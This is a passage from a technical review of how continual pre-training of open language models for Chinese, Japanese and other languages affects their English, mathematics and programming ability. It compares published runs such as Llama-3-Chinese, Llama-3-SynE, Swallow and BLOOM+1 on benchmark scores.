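For Geely's version, Xi and colleagues mixed Chinese web text and posts from the question site Zhihu with English text, mathematics and code. The model's scores in English, mathematics and programming barely moved. It solved six more of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K and one more on HumanEval. This is weak evidence that the right recipe avoids the damage, because the model gained only 1.7 points on C-Eval and there are reasons to doubt that the raw-text training changed it much.

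The team chose the share of Chinese text and the learning rate together. They trained Llama 3 8B with various combinations of the two, stopping each run at nearly 100 billion tokens, and drew contour maps of the loss on held-out text and the average test score. They used test scores as well as loss because a model that trains on no new language will have a low loss simply because the text resembles its earlier training data.

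On the map of test scores, they located the peaks and fitted a line through them:

share of Chinese (%) = 116.67 × log(learning rate) + 1085.00

On the map of loss, they took the direction in which the loss fell fastest:

share of Chinese (%) = −0.33 × log(learning rate) + 29.67

The lines cross where the logarithm of the learning rate is about −9.02 and the share is about 33%. With base-10 logarithms, that is a learning rate of about 10⁻⁹. The team used this learning rate and share for the final 8B model. For the 70B model, they lowered the learning rate to 10⁻¹⁰ and adjusted the share.

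The first line is too steep to guide other projects. It runs from 0% Chinese at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 100% at 3.6 × 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁵, the rate Chen and colleagues used, it gives a Chinese share of 502%, and at the 70B model's rate it gives a negative share. The team also chose the settings by averaging scores on the same tests it used to report the final model's results. That tends to favour settings that did well by luck, so even the small gains may be inflated.

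A learning rate of 10⁻⁹ is one ten-thousandth of Chen and colleagues' rate. With AdamW, the rescaling method that Geely used, each step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Each step covered 256 stretches of 2,048 tokens, so 100 billion tokens took about 191,000 steps. Even if every step pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would move by at most about 0.0002. At Chen and colleagues' rate, a weight can move that far in about 20 steps. Training on Geely's full corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens could still move a weight by only about 0.003.

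The stated learning rates could also be wrong. Training software normally keeps a precise copy of the weights as 32-bit numbers, which are about 10⁻⁹ apart near 0.01, a typical size for a weight. Steps of 10⁻¹⁰ would be rounded away, leaving most of the 70B model's weights unchanged. Yet that model gained 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on HumanEval, and Xi and colleagues describe both scores as improving throughout training. If the fitted lines used natural logarithms, they would cross at a learning rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the usual range.

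Another experiment suggests that the training had some effect. After training the 8B model on raw text, the team put it through instruction tuning and preference tuning. When they left out either the continual pre-training or the Chinese examples in the later stages, the final model did worse on all three Chinese tests they tried. Its score fell by at least 8.7 points on questions about which noun a pronoun refers to. If the learning rate really was 10⁻⁹, this would be hard to explain except by chance or some other difference between the runs.

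Most of the improvement in Chinese seems to have come from those later stages. A score for summarising Chinese text rose only from 9.64 to 9.76 during continual pre-training, but was 14.0 after instruction tuning. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which often did not answer Chinese requests in Chinese, scored 6.0. Translation from Chinese into English improved from 21.8 to 26.5, and the score on English trivia questions stayed almost the same, at 65.0 against 65.3. Xi and colleagues gave no mathematics or programming scores for the instruction-tuned models, so the effect of the later stages on those abilities is unknown.

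Whichever learning rate is right, Geely's run is weak evidence that a developer can add a language without weakening a model's other abilities. The model kept those abilities, as it would have without this training, but it gained very little Chinese from the raw text.

### A larger gain in Chinese at a small cost

Llama-3-SynE is better evidence because it gained 8.8 points on C-Eval and 6.3 on CMMLU. Chen and colleagues wanted to improve both Chinese and scientific reasoning, and only about 19 billion of their 100 billion training tokens were Chinese. The rest included about 12 billion tokens of code and 8 billion of mathematics, and English web pages, books and academic papers. The team raised the learning rate gradually to 10⁻⁵ over the first 10 billion tokens and then held it there.

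In the first stage, which took up most of the training, one fifth of the text was Chinese. The team started with Chinese text that the model already predicted fairly well and moved on to harder text. In preliminary experiments, this order had reduced the damage to English. They also sorted web pages into 11 topics per language and planned to give more weight to any topic on which the model was getting worse. After each round of about 40 billion tokens, they measured the change in perplexity Δp for each topic and multiplied that topic's share of the data by:

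f = 1 + 0.4 × Δp / (largest change in any topic, ignoring its sign)

They then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose law and medicine each make up half of the text, and perplexity rises by 0.2 on law but falls by 0.4 on medicine. Law's share is multiplied by 1.2 and medicine's by 0.6, so after rescaling, law makes up two thirds of the text and medicine one third. The rounds were so long that the team could make only about two such adjustments. They also did not publish a run without the adjustments, so it is unclear how much the method contributed.

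The second stage added synthetic exercises. A language model wrote questions and worked answers based on scientific web pages. Another wrote programming problems and solutions, modelled on problems from the coding site LeetCode. The team added the programming exercises, about 1.4 million in the final data, because early runs had sharply reduced Llama 3's scores on HumanEval and MBPP. The data in this stage was 10% Chinese, 70% English and 20% synthetic.

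Scores rose on every mathematics test, including by 12 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K. The training included a large amount of mathematical text and many worked problems, so these gains are not evidence that learning Chinese helped with mathematics. In programming, the tuned model solved nine more problems on HumanEval and seven fewer of the 500 on MBPP. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The MMLU score fell by 1.4 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the fall is probably real, though it is small compared with the gain in Chinese.

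Chen and colleagues' trials of their methods on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, show how easily a model can lose programming ability. They trained it on 5 billion tokens selected by the same rules as in the first stage. Its C-Eval score rose from 25.1 to 30.0 and its MMLU score from 25.7 to 28.4, but its MBPP score fell from 13.4% to 4.6%, and the number of HumanEval problems it solved fell from 17 to 8. When synthetic exercises replaced 1 billion of the tokens, it solved 15 HumanEval problems, but its MBPP score reached only 6.8%. With other shares of synthetic data, from 10% to 40%, its MBPP score was no higher than 8.6%.

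So exercises in the right format helped, but they didn't fully restore the small model's programming ability. They also raised its C-Eval score further, to 34.6, so in this case better retention did not weaken its Chinese. The learning rate for TinyLlama was 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate for Llama 3, which may be one reason the small model lost more.

### Tuning a model that already follows instructions

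The Llama 3 projects all started from the model Meta had trained only on raw text. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, started instead from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They trained it further on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

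Tuning for Chinese hardly lowered the model's English exam scores. MMLU rose from 46.6 to 49.1, while two English tests of science and common sense fell by 1.6 and 1.0 points. The score on a Traditional Chinese version of C-Eval rose only from 32.9 to 33.4, so the model had not learned much exam knowledge in Chinese. The training mainly changed the language the model wrote in. It continued 83.5% of Chinese prompts in Chinese, up from fewer than 1% before the training.

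The Chinese text that the model generated after tuning was often poor. Li and Lee measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences that duplicate another in the same text. That share rose from 10% to 55% with Chinese prompts and from 8% to 14% with English prompts. A classifier marked 5.7% of the model's Chinese outputs as toxic, up from 0.2%, while the figure for English stayed below 0.1%. The model's score for truthfulness in English fell from 44.6 to 40.2.

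Much of this looks like a partial return to how Llama 2 behaved before Meta's instruction and safety training. That earlier model continued 79% of Chinese prompts in Chinese, repeated itself even more, and produced toxic text in a fifth to a quarter of cases. Training on raw Chinese text may have done more to undo Meta's instruction and safety training than to teach the model about Chinese.

Li and Lee also tested LoRA, which matters for Llama-3-Chinese because developers often expect frozen weights to protect old abilities. Full training and LoRA gave these results on Chinese prompts:

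| Method | Learning rate | Output in Chinese | Repetition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All weights trained | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 55% | 5.7% |
| LoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 29% | 24% | 0.8% |
| LoRA | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 62% | 8.0% |

At the lower learning rate, LoRA did less damage than full training but also changed the output language much less. At the higher rate, it changed the language slightly more than full training and did slightly more damage. In this experiment, LoRA protected the model mainly by changing it less. Freezing particular layers or parts of the network had similar results, and the versions that wrote more Chinese also tended to repeat themselves more.

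A much smaller project found no loss in English. In *HSKBenchmark*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate how people learn Chinese as a second language. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on 79 textbooks, arranged by the levels of China's official proficiency exam, and on 16,462 writing exercises. At each level they trained it on the textbooks first and then on the exercises. Its essay score from an automatic marker rose from 70.0 to 81.8 out of 100, close to the 84.0 the marker gave to learners who had originally scored 90 in the exam.

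The model's MMLU score did not decline during training, and its C-Eval score rose slightly. The textbooks contained only 6.8 million tokens, less than one hundredth of what Li and Lee used, so there was less opportunity for forgetting. The result still shows that a model can get better at writing Chinese without a visible loss on English exams. Neither this project nor Li and Lee tested mathematics or code.

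### What separates the runs that lost ability

The table shows the change in score from the base model, in points. The figures for Llama-3-Chinese come from Chen and colleagues, who tested both models under the same conditions.

| Run | Extra training text | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Chinese | 120 GB of Chinese | +0.7 | −2.5 | −53.6 | −26.8 |
| Geely's Llama 3 8B | About one third Chinese, with English, mathematics and code | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
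| Llama-3-SynE | About one fifth Chinese, with English, mathematics, code and exercises | +8.8 | −1.4 | +6.4 | +5.5 |
| Li and Lee | 1 billion tokens of Chinese | +0.5 (Traditional Chinese version) | +2.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Chinese textbooks and exercises | Slight gain | No loss | Not tested | Not tested |

The runs differ most clearly in their training text. Llama-3-Chinese, the only run with a measured collapse in mathematics and code, trained on Chinese text alone. Both runs that kept these abilities included mathematics and code in their training text. The amount of Chinese learned does not explain the difference, because Llama-3-SynE gained by far the most on the Chinese exams and lost little elsewhere. The form of the text also mattered in the TinyLlama trials, where exercises with answers preserved more programming ability than the ordinary mixture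 did.

The size of the change to the weights is a second likely cause. Li and Lee's two LoRA runs used the same text and differed only in the learning rate, and the higher rate did more damage. The size of the change could also explain Geely's result. But no two of the Llama 3 runs differ in only one respect. Llama-3-Chinese and Llama-3-SynE differ in the text, the training method and the amount of training, so comparing them can't show how much of the damage a mixture with mathematics and code would have prevented.

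All the base models in the table date from 2023 or 2024 and had a lot of room to improve in Chinese. Developers can now start from open models that are much stronger in Chinese. Yang and colleagues, for instance, built their automatic marker on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B because it was already good at Chinese for its size. A model like that has less to gain from more Chinese text, so the same loss in code would be harder to justify. We can't tell from the Llama results whether it would lose as much.

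Whether tuning appears to have harmed a model also depends on the tests used. The two Llama 2 projects found no loss on MMLU, but Llama-3-Chinese would also have looked nearly unharmed on that test alone. Chen and colleagues found that it kept 96% of its base model's MMLU score but only 27% of its HumanEval score.

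## What happens with other target languages, and to languages left out of the training?

The Swallow models are open models that a group at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's national research institute AIST has tuned for Japanese. The group has tuned a series of them since 2023, so its results show whether newer models still get worse at English.

### The first Swallow models

Fujii and colleagues made the first Swallow models by training three sizes of Llama 2 on about 100 billion tokens each. Nine tenths of the text was Japanese, nearly all of it from web pages. The other tenth was English replay, half from web pages and half from research papers. The table gives scores before and after this training. The translation scores are BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

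| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight Japanese tests | 32.0 → 39.4 | 39.6 → 46.3 | 48.3 → 55.3 |
| Average of six English tests | 49.0 → 44.0 | 54.0 → 49.2 | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (English quiz questions) | 62.7 → 48.4 | 72.6 → 58.5 | 82.4 → 77.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 58.6 → 53.1 | 61.5 → 56.6 | 67.4 → 64.6 |
| SQuAD2 (answering from an English passage) | 32.1 → 31.3 | 36.8 → 34.1 | 37.7 → 37.5 |
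| GSM8K (school mathematics in English) | 14.1 → 11.3 | 24.0 → 20.4 | 52.8 → 48.7 |
| Translation, English to Japanese | 17.8 → 25.1 | 21.5 → 27.2 | 26.4 → 30.4 |
| Translation, Japanese to English | 17.4 → 15.1 | 19.8 → 17.7 | 24.0 → 23.0 |

The Japanese average rose by about 7 points at every size. The English average fell by 5.0 points at 7B, 4.8 at 13B and 2.3 at 70B. TriviaQA accounts for almost half of the English loss in the two smaller models, and its fall can't be chance because the test has nearly 18,000 questions. TriviaQA requires the model to recall facts. Scores fell much less on SQuAD2, which supplies a passage to answer from. So the smaller models' ability to recall facts in English seems to have suffered more than their ability to read it. The choice of replay text may have contributed, since research papers contain few answers to quiz questions.

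In mathematics, the models improved in Japanese but got worse in English. The 70B model's score on Japanese school problems rose from 35.6 to 48.4, while its score on the English GSM8K fell to 48.7. The two scores ended up nearly equal, both below the original English score. Fujii and colleagues conclude that the model had not fully carried its English reasoning over into Japanese.

Translation into Japanese improved, but translation into English worsened. The tuned models had been trained on far more Japanese than Llama 2, so a poorer understanding of Japanese is an unlikely cause. More probably, they had become worse at writing English or at sticking to the task. Extra data could repair this. In a separate experiment, Fujii and colleagues added about 22 million pairs of matching Japanese and English sentences to the training. Scores were 14% to 51% higher for translation into English and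 9% to 24% higher for translation into Japanese than after the same training without the pairs. The pairs did not consistently change other abilities, so they did not improve English in general.

### Does the English loss persist in newer versions?

In the group's own tests, later Swallow models lost much less of their English ability than the first ones, and some of the largest lost none. The group released a Japanese version of Llama 3 in July 2024, and its website, Swallow LLM, describes that model's decline in English as small. The next version, built on Llama 3.1 8B, gained 6.3 points in Japanese. According to Swallow LLM, the group adjusted the ratio of Japanese to English text between two releases.

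Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) reports that continual pre-training of Google's Gemma 2 changed the average of ten English tests by −1.3 points at 2B, −0.2 at 9B and +1.0 at 27B. The Japanese average rose by 7.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points respectively. These averages cover different tests from those of 2024, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

A larger gap in English appeared during instruction tuning, for which the group used no English examples. The finished 2B model scored 5.8 points below Google's own instruction-tuned version in English, and the 9B model scored 3.8 points below. Most of this gap arose because the Swallow models improved less during instruction tuning than Google's did. Google's tuning raised the 2B model's English score from 43.9 to 48.9, whereas the Swallow group's raised it only from 42.6 to 43.1. The 2B model therefore lost 1.3 of the 5.8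 points in continual pre-training, and the other 4.5 came from its smaller gain in instruction tuning.

The newest releases, from February 2026, start from stronger models. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), from the same project, describes forgetting as a key challenge with such models, especially in mathematics and code. Swallow LLM reports that an earlier version of Llama 3.3 70B had this problem, losing 14.0 points on a Japanese programming test.

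For the Japanese versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the group used about 200 billion tokens. Nearly half of these came from Japanese web pages, and the rest included English, mathematics, code and worked answers. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) gives these results in English:

- The 8B model averaged 69.4 and did not surpass Alibaba's finished Qwen3 8B.
- The 30B model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, averaged 73.2 and also fell short of Alibaba's version.
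- The 32B model averaged 79.2 and beat Alibaba's version on many of the tests.

Only the 32B comparison is between a tuned model and the model it was built from. The group built the two smaller models from versions that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length, but compared them with versions that Alibaba had finished itself. A lower score could therefore mean that Alibaba's later training was better, not that the Japanese text did damage. The 8B model's results at each stage suggest that the later training explains the lower scores, because continual pre-training improved almost every score over the unfinished base model. The Japanese versions of OpenAI's open models, which Swallow LLM released on the same day, scored higher on some English tests and lower on others.

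A test from outside the group gave less favourable results. In *JOR-Bench*, Jinnai (2026) gave the Qwen3 and Qwen3 Swallow models 1,319 planning problems in English and Japanese, such as how to schedule workers at the lowest cost, and had them write a Python program to find each answer. With English questions, the Swallow models scored on average 18.7 points below Qwen3 at 8B and 13.7 points below at 32B. Yet the developers state in their model card, Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026), that the training prevented forgetting in mathematics and coding.

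However, Jinnai's result does not show a loss of English ability. The smaller Swallow model was even further behind on Japanese questions, by 23.5 points. Many of its failures also had little to do with planning. On one of the five sets of problems, it left out the required code block in 37.9% of its English answers, compared with 20.7% for Qwen3 8B. When Jinnai asked for a different software library on the same problems, the order reversed, with Swallow 8B solving 13.8% and Qwen3 8B none, although Qwen3 8B had solved 38.9% with the first library. A company's further-tuned version of Swallow 8B, trained partly on problems of this kind, solved 85.2% with the first library. The large gaps probably reflect which forms of answer each model had been trained to give more than what it had forgotten.

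The improvement since 2024 can't be credited to better base models alone, because the training data also changed. The first Swallow models were trained on 90% Japanese text, with no separate set of program code. By 2026 the Japanese share was about half, and the group had added mathematics, code and worked answers to protect the abilities the models already had.

### New languages for BLOOM and familiar ones for Llama 3.1

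*BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether a base model that already handles many languages can absorb another without much harm. It used BLOOM, an open model from 2022 trained on 46 languages, with English making up 30% of the text. The study added eight languages that BLOOM's developers had left out, one at a time: German, Russian, Bulgarian, Thai, Turkish, Greek, Korean and Guarani. The versions of BLOOM tested had 560 million to 7.1 billion weights. Each run used about 204 million tokens, roughly one five-hundredth of the amount used for the first Swallow models, and included no English replay.

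BLOOM had already been trained on 46 languages, but even a short run of training all its weights on a new one made its English worse at every model size. Forgetting in English was measured only with XNLI, a test in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The results therefore don't show whether BLOOM also lost facts, as Llama 2 did.

Training on small amounts of text could also make a model worse in the target language. A 3-billion-weight version of BLOOM did worse than before on some Russian and Turkish tests when it was trained on fewer than the full 100,000 text samples. Yong and colleagues estimate that a new language needs around 100 million tokens. They had only about 1 million for Guarani, so a full run would repeat the same text about 200 times. Only models with more than 3 billion weights improved in Guarani.

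Starting from an instruction-tuned model created a further problem. Yong and colleagues took the smallest version of BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM after instruction tuning, froze its weights, and trained small added modules on raw German text. The model's typical accuracy on the German version of XNLI fell from about 38.5% to 33%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained the modules on plain BLOOM and then attached them to BLOOMZ, BLOOMZ kept its ability to answer. The German text therefore caused the damage only when the modules learned from it while attached to the instruction-tuned model.

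German and Thai were new to BLOOM, but Llama 3.1 8B could already translate both into English fairly well. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tuned the Llama model on each language, using LoRA and about 100 million tokens. Tuning on ordinary text in the target language barely changed the model's translations. The BLEU score rose from 42.7 to 43.5 for German to English and fell from 34.9 to 34.6 for English to German. For Thai, the scores in both directions stayed within half a point of the base model's.

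Brinton and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 had little left to learn because it was already good at both languages, and that it may even have already been trained on some of the same documents. The small amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure had a large effect on Xhosa, a South African language in which the model was much weaker. The score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8.

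A model could still get worse at a language it already knew. When Brinton and colleagues trained on pairs of translated sentences instead of ordinary text, the score for English to Thai fell from 15.2 to 10.3, a loss of about a third, even though the pairs were supposed to teach that direction. The training on ordinary text included replay from other languages and the paired training did not, so the format of the text may not have caused the difference.

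### What happens to third languages?

Brinton and colleagues also made some of the few direct measurements of third languages. Training on sentence pairs gives the clearest comparison, because that text contained only English and the target language. The table shows how this training changed Llama 3.1 8B's BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Target language | From the target | From French | From German | From Xhosa |
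|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | +8.0 | −4.4 | −2.9 | (target) |
| German | +0.3 | −0.7 | (target) | −1.9 |
| Thai | −1.6 | −0.8 | Not reported | −1.9 |

All the third languages in the table scored lower after tuning, but their relatedness to the target language does not explain the size of the drop. French is related to German and not to Thai, yet its score fell by almost the same amount after tuning on either. Xhosa is related to neither, and its score also fell by the same amount both times. Tuning a smaller model, TinyAya 3B, on Xhosa pairs also lowered its scores, by 2.6 points in French and 0.6 in German.

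A test of grammar gave a similar result. After training on Xhosa and English pairs, Llama 3.1 still preferred the grammatical sentence in 99.2% of English cases, almost as often as before. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.2% in French and from 97.9% to 95.7% in German, so its error rate nearly tripled in French and roughly doubled in German. Brinton and colleagues warn against reading much into differences so close to a perfect score. If the pattern is real, the English half of each pair may have worked as replay for English, while French and German had no replay.

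A language left out of the training may also gain. Translation from Xhosa into English improved by 2.3 points after training on ordinary German text. German and Xhosa are not related, so relatedness would not explain the gain. Training on ordinary Thai text had no such effect. With only one run for each language, the gain could be chance.

Evidence of benefits to related languages comes mainly from training on many languages together. In Ahuja and Blevins's joint training on 32 languages, related third languages gained far more in translation into English than out of it, so a model can apparently learn to understand a neighbouring language without learning to write it. With so many languages involved, however, this is weak evidence of what tuning for one language would do. Sailor2's decline in other languages is weak evidence for the same reason, because its developers trained it on a group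 of Southeast Asian languages.

This evidence is thin because the results for single target languages come from one paper, which trained each version once and tested three other languages, mostly by translating into English. The results don't support the idea that related languages gain and distant ones lose, but they are too few to refute it. Larger studies have measured how dozens of languages affect one another, but only in models that learn them together rather than one after another. A better test would tune the same base model separately for several languages, using equal amounts of similar text, and then check each version on a dozen other languages at varying distances from the target. It would test writing as well as understanding, and repeat each run.

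### Prior knowledge, script, size and amount of training

How well the base model already knew the target language seems to affect both how much it improves in that language and how much it loses in others. In the runs on sentence pairs, training on Xhosa produced by far the largest gain, but it also hurt French about six times as much as training on German did. Text that a model predicts badly tends to produce steeper gradients, so it may move the weights further from values that worked well for French. The sentence pairs for the three languages may also have differed in quality, and three runs are too few to separate the two explanations. The newer Swallow models show the same pattern for gains. On questions about Japan, the Swallow versions of OpenAI's models improved by 11 to 13 points and those of Qwen3 by about 4, but the OpenAI versions also trained on twice as much text.

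Yong and colleagues found that BLOOM learned new languages about equally well whether or not it had already been trained on their script, and that language family and word order also mattered little. They did not compare losses in English by script. The only hint about losses comes from Llama 3.1, where tuning for German, which uses the Latin script, and for Thai, which has its own, led to nearly identical losses in French and Xhosa.

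Larger models often lost less English, but the reason is uncertain. The 70B version of the first Swallow lost about half as much as the smaller ones, but its developers also trained it at half the learning rate. The 7B and 13B versions shared a learning rate and lost almost the same amount. Gemma 2's losses shrank more steadily from 2B to 27B. However, BLOOM's English got worse at every size Yong and colleagues tested, though the largest had only 7.1 billion weights.

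The amount of extra training alone is a poor predictor of how much a model loses in other languages. BLOOM lost English after 0.2 billion tokens, while the 32B version of Qwen3 Swallow improved on many English tests after about 200 billion. BLOOM's extra text was all in the new language, whereas Qwen3 Swallow's included English, mathematics and code. More tokens did help the target language, at least within a single project. Fujii and colleagues tested their models about every 20 billion tokens. The first 20 billion brought the largest gain in Japanese, and scores kept rising up to 100 billion, but by less each time. They published English scores only for the finished models, so it is unknown whether stopping early would have prevented much of the loss in English.

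## Does tuning for a human language weaken programming ability?

Program code is in many ways one more language for a model to learn, with its own vocabulary, grammar and body of text. Most web pages contain no code, and programmers often write about code in English whatever their first language. Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, note that open-source projects and help sites such as Stack Overflow are largely in English. A developer who trains a model only on web pages in Japanese or Ukrainian therefore gives it very little code. No part of the training then aims to lower the loss on code, so training steps that happen to raise it go uncorrected.

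A small rise in a model's error rate does more harm in code than in English prose, where few readers would notice it. Suppose a program takes 100 tokens, all of which have to be right. If the model gets each one right with probability 0.995, the program works 61% of the time. If tuning lowers that probability to 0.99, the program works only 37% of the time, although the loss per token has risen by only 0.005.

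Tuning can weaken programming ability even when the new text isn't in another human language, as the fall in MAmmoTH2's programming scores suggested. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) tuned models on one company's code and retested them on public exercises. Pass rates fell by an average of 24.1% on HumanEval and 11.7% on MBPP, while scores for translating between Java and C# changed by less than 1%. Tuning on any large body of text unlike short Python exercises might have a similar effect.

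### How to measure programming ability

Programming tests run the code that the model writes. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem. The usual score is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, researchers have the model write n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and compute:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

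Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The test score is the average over all the problems. Most projects report pass@1. If the model still finds the solution but less reliably, pass@1 can fall a long way while pass@5 hardly changes.

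A developer who tunes a model for Japanese should test its programming ability with requests in both English and Japanese. A loss of programming ability shows most clearly in the English score, because understanding Japanese better doesn't help with English requests. In the Japanese score, better understanding of the requests can hide the loss. Since August 2025, Swallow LLM's leaderboard has used both JHumanEval, a Japanese version of HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench, which has English requests. These two tests contain different problems, so a developer who wants to measure the effect of the request language needs to compare JHumanEval with the original HumanEval instead.

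Most of these tests also use only Python. *Multi-LCB* (2026) extends LiveCodeBench to 12 programming languages and shows that a model's ability can vary widely between them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at its medium reasoning setting, scored between 78.0% and 85.9% in every language, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 63.1% in Python, 43.1% in Scala and 42.6% in Rust. If tuning first harmed the languages a model is weaker in, a Python test would miss it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a language-tuned model and its base model across several programming languages.

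### Does the language of the request matter?

With strong models, the language of a programming request now makes little difference. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 100 tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real faults in existing software, into 11 languages. On average, GPT-4.1 scored 1.3 points lower than in English, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.3 points lower. Most of the material in these tasks is code, which stayed the same. On general research tasks, where nearly all of the request was translated, the score fell from 47.4% to 35.8%.

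Later work found similarly small effects. In *ToFu*, Ruan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SWE-bench tasks in ten languages and found that translating the requests into English first raised its score by an average of 2.5 points. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 460 Python and Java tasks, with translations checked by native speakers. Chinese requests, however, consistently led to more correct Python than English ones, though this advantage did not fully carry over to a test of writing whole classes.

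Weaker models depend much more on the request language. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) tested models on contest problems in Japanese and Chinese, and on machine translations of them into English. On one group of problems, Google's translation from Japanese raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by 26.0 points, to 75.7%, but translation from Chinese raised it by only 1.6 points. The model presumably understood Chinese much better than Japanese. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far stronger model, lost 9.5 points after translation from either language, perhaps because the translations introduced errors. In *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 2* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 74% of the problems when the requests were in Bangla and 81% after they were translated into English.

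Tuning can make a small model that reads the target language poorly more useful for programming requests written in that language, even if its programming gets slightly worse. Translating the requests into English can provide some of the same benefit without tuning.

Translation can also make working programs look wrong. Jinnai describes a problem about carrying ducks to shore by boat and canoe in the shortest time. The expected answer is the total time, 1,160 minutes, but the Japanese version asks how many times to use each vessel. A Japanese-tuned model planned the trips correctly but was marked wrong because it printed the numbers of trips, 12 and 23. Jinnai found the same kind of error in Qwen3-32B, whose share of wrong answers on that set of problems rose from 9.8% in English to 18.4% in Japanese.

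### What happens when only the code changes

The Swallow group ran the most carefully controlled experiments on code in a language-tuning mixture. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* describes 13 runs that each continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens. About 27 billion tokens were Japanese, 15 billion were English and 8 billion (16%) were Python code. Only the code differed between runs. The table shows some of the final scores.

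| Code in the mixture | HumanEval | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (English exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2, a large public collection | 36.9 | 50.3 | 63.4 |
| The same, without files containing syntax errors | 37.9 | 51.6 | 63.3 |
| Also without files that a style checker rated poorly | 39.5 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| The remaining files, rewritten in a consistent style | 48.6 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
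| Rewritten again as complete, efficient programs (SwallowCode) | 54.0 | 51.1 | 63.2 |
| Stack-Edu, a public collection filtered for educational value | 37.0 | 50.9 | 63.5 |

Rewriting the code made far more difference than filtering it. Models trained on the final version scored 17 points higher than those trained on the original collection, too large a difference to put down to chance, even on a test of only 164 problems. Filtering alone added less than 3 points, which could be chance. The amount of code was the same in every run, so a developer can't judge a mixture by its percentage of code alone. Scores in mathematics and on English exams hardly changed.

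The larger Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the code, so the smaller model may have learned some of its programming ability from the larger one. The team argues that the gain came from better data, since the files contained only code and no requests or answers. But short, complete, well-documented functions resemble HumanEval solutions, so the new code may have suited this test particularly well.

MBPP scores, by contrast, fell by about 10 points after the first rewriting, because the rewritten code followed Python's standard naming style. The trained model changed function names such as "is_Power_Of_Two" to lower case, so the test program couldn't find them. The team stopped using MBPP because the drop was weak evidence about the model's ability to program.

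These experiments do not isolate the effect of adding Japanese, because all 13 runs included the same Japanese text. With code from The Stack v2, the HumanEval score fell early in training and then partly or fully recovered, which the team attributes to forgetting followed by adaptation. A change in code collection, learning rate or language could contribute to such a drop. The model scored about the same when one tenth of the rewritten code had comments translated into Japanese (53.3) as it did without them (54.0).

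The team also trained a version on 70% English text, 20% code and 10% mathematics. It scored 58.3 on HumanEval, 4.3 points more than the best run with Japanese, and the team suggests that a high proportion of Japanese may hold back such scores when training is short. But this version also had a quarter more code and a set of mathematical text that the other runs lacked. The difference is also small enough to be chance. A clean test would replace the 27 billion Japanese tokens with English ones and keep the same 8 billion tokens of code.

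### Code scores before and after tuning

Few language-tuning projects publish programming scores for both the base and tuned models. The table lists the clearest cases, with score changes in points.

| Tuned model | Code in the extra training | Test | Language of requests | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Chinese 8B | No | HumanEval | English | −26.8 |
| Geely's Llama 3 8B | Yes | HumanEval | English | +0.6 |
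| Llama-3-SynE 8B | Yes, with exercises | HumanEval | English | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Yes | JOR-Bench, average of five sets | English | −13.7 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Yes | JOR-Bench, average of five sets | Japanese | −7.4 |

The Llama results fit the idea that the training mixture needs to include code, although those projects also differed in other ways. No project in the table trained two versions that differed only in whether the mixture contained code. That comparison would cost little relative to a full project, and it would show how much including code protects programming ability.

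The results for Qwen3 Swallow 32B show that including code does not guarantee good results on every programming test, although the answer format may explain some of the gap on JOR-Bench, Jinnai's set of planning problems. A simple loss of programming ability would not explain the pattern, because the Swallow model did much better than Qwen3-32B on the hardest set despite its lower average. On that set, which includes job scheduling and aircraft landings, it solved 42.0% of the problems in English and 45.1% in Japanese, compared with 25.9% and 19.5% for Qwen3-32B.

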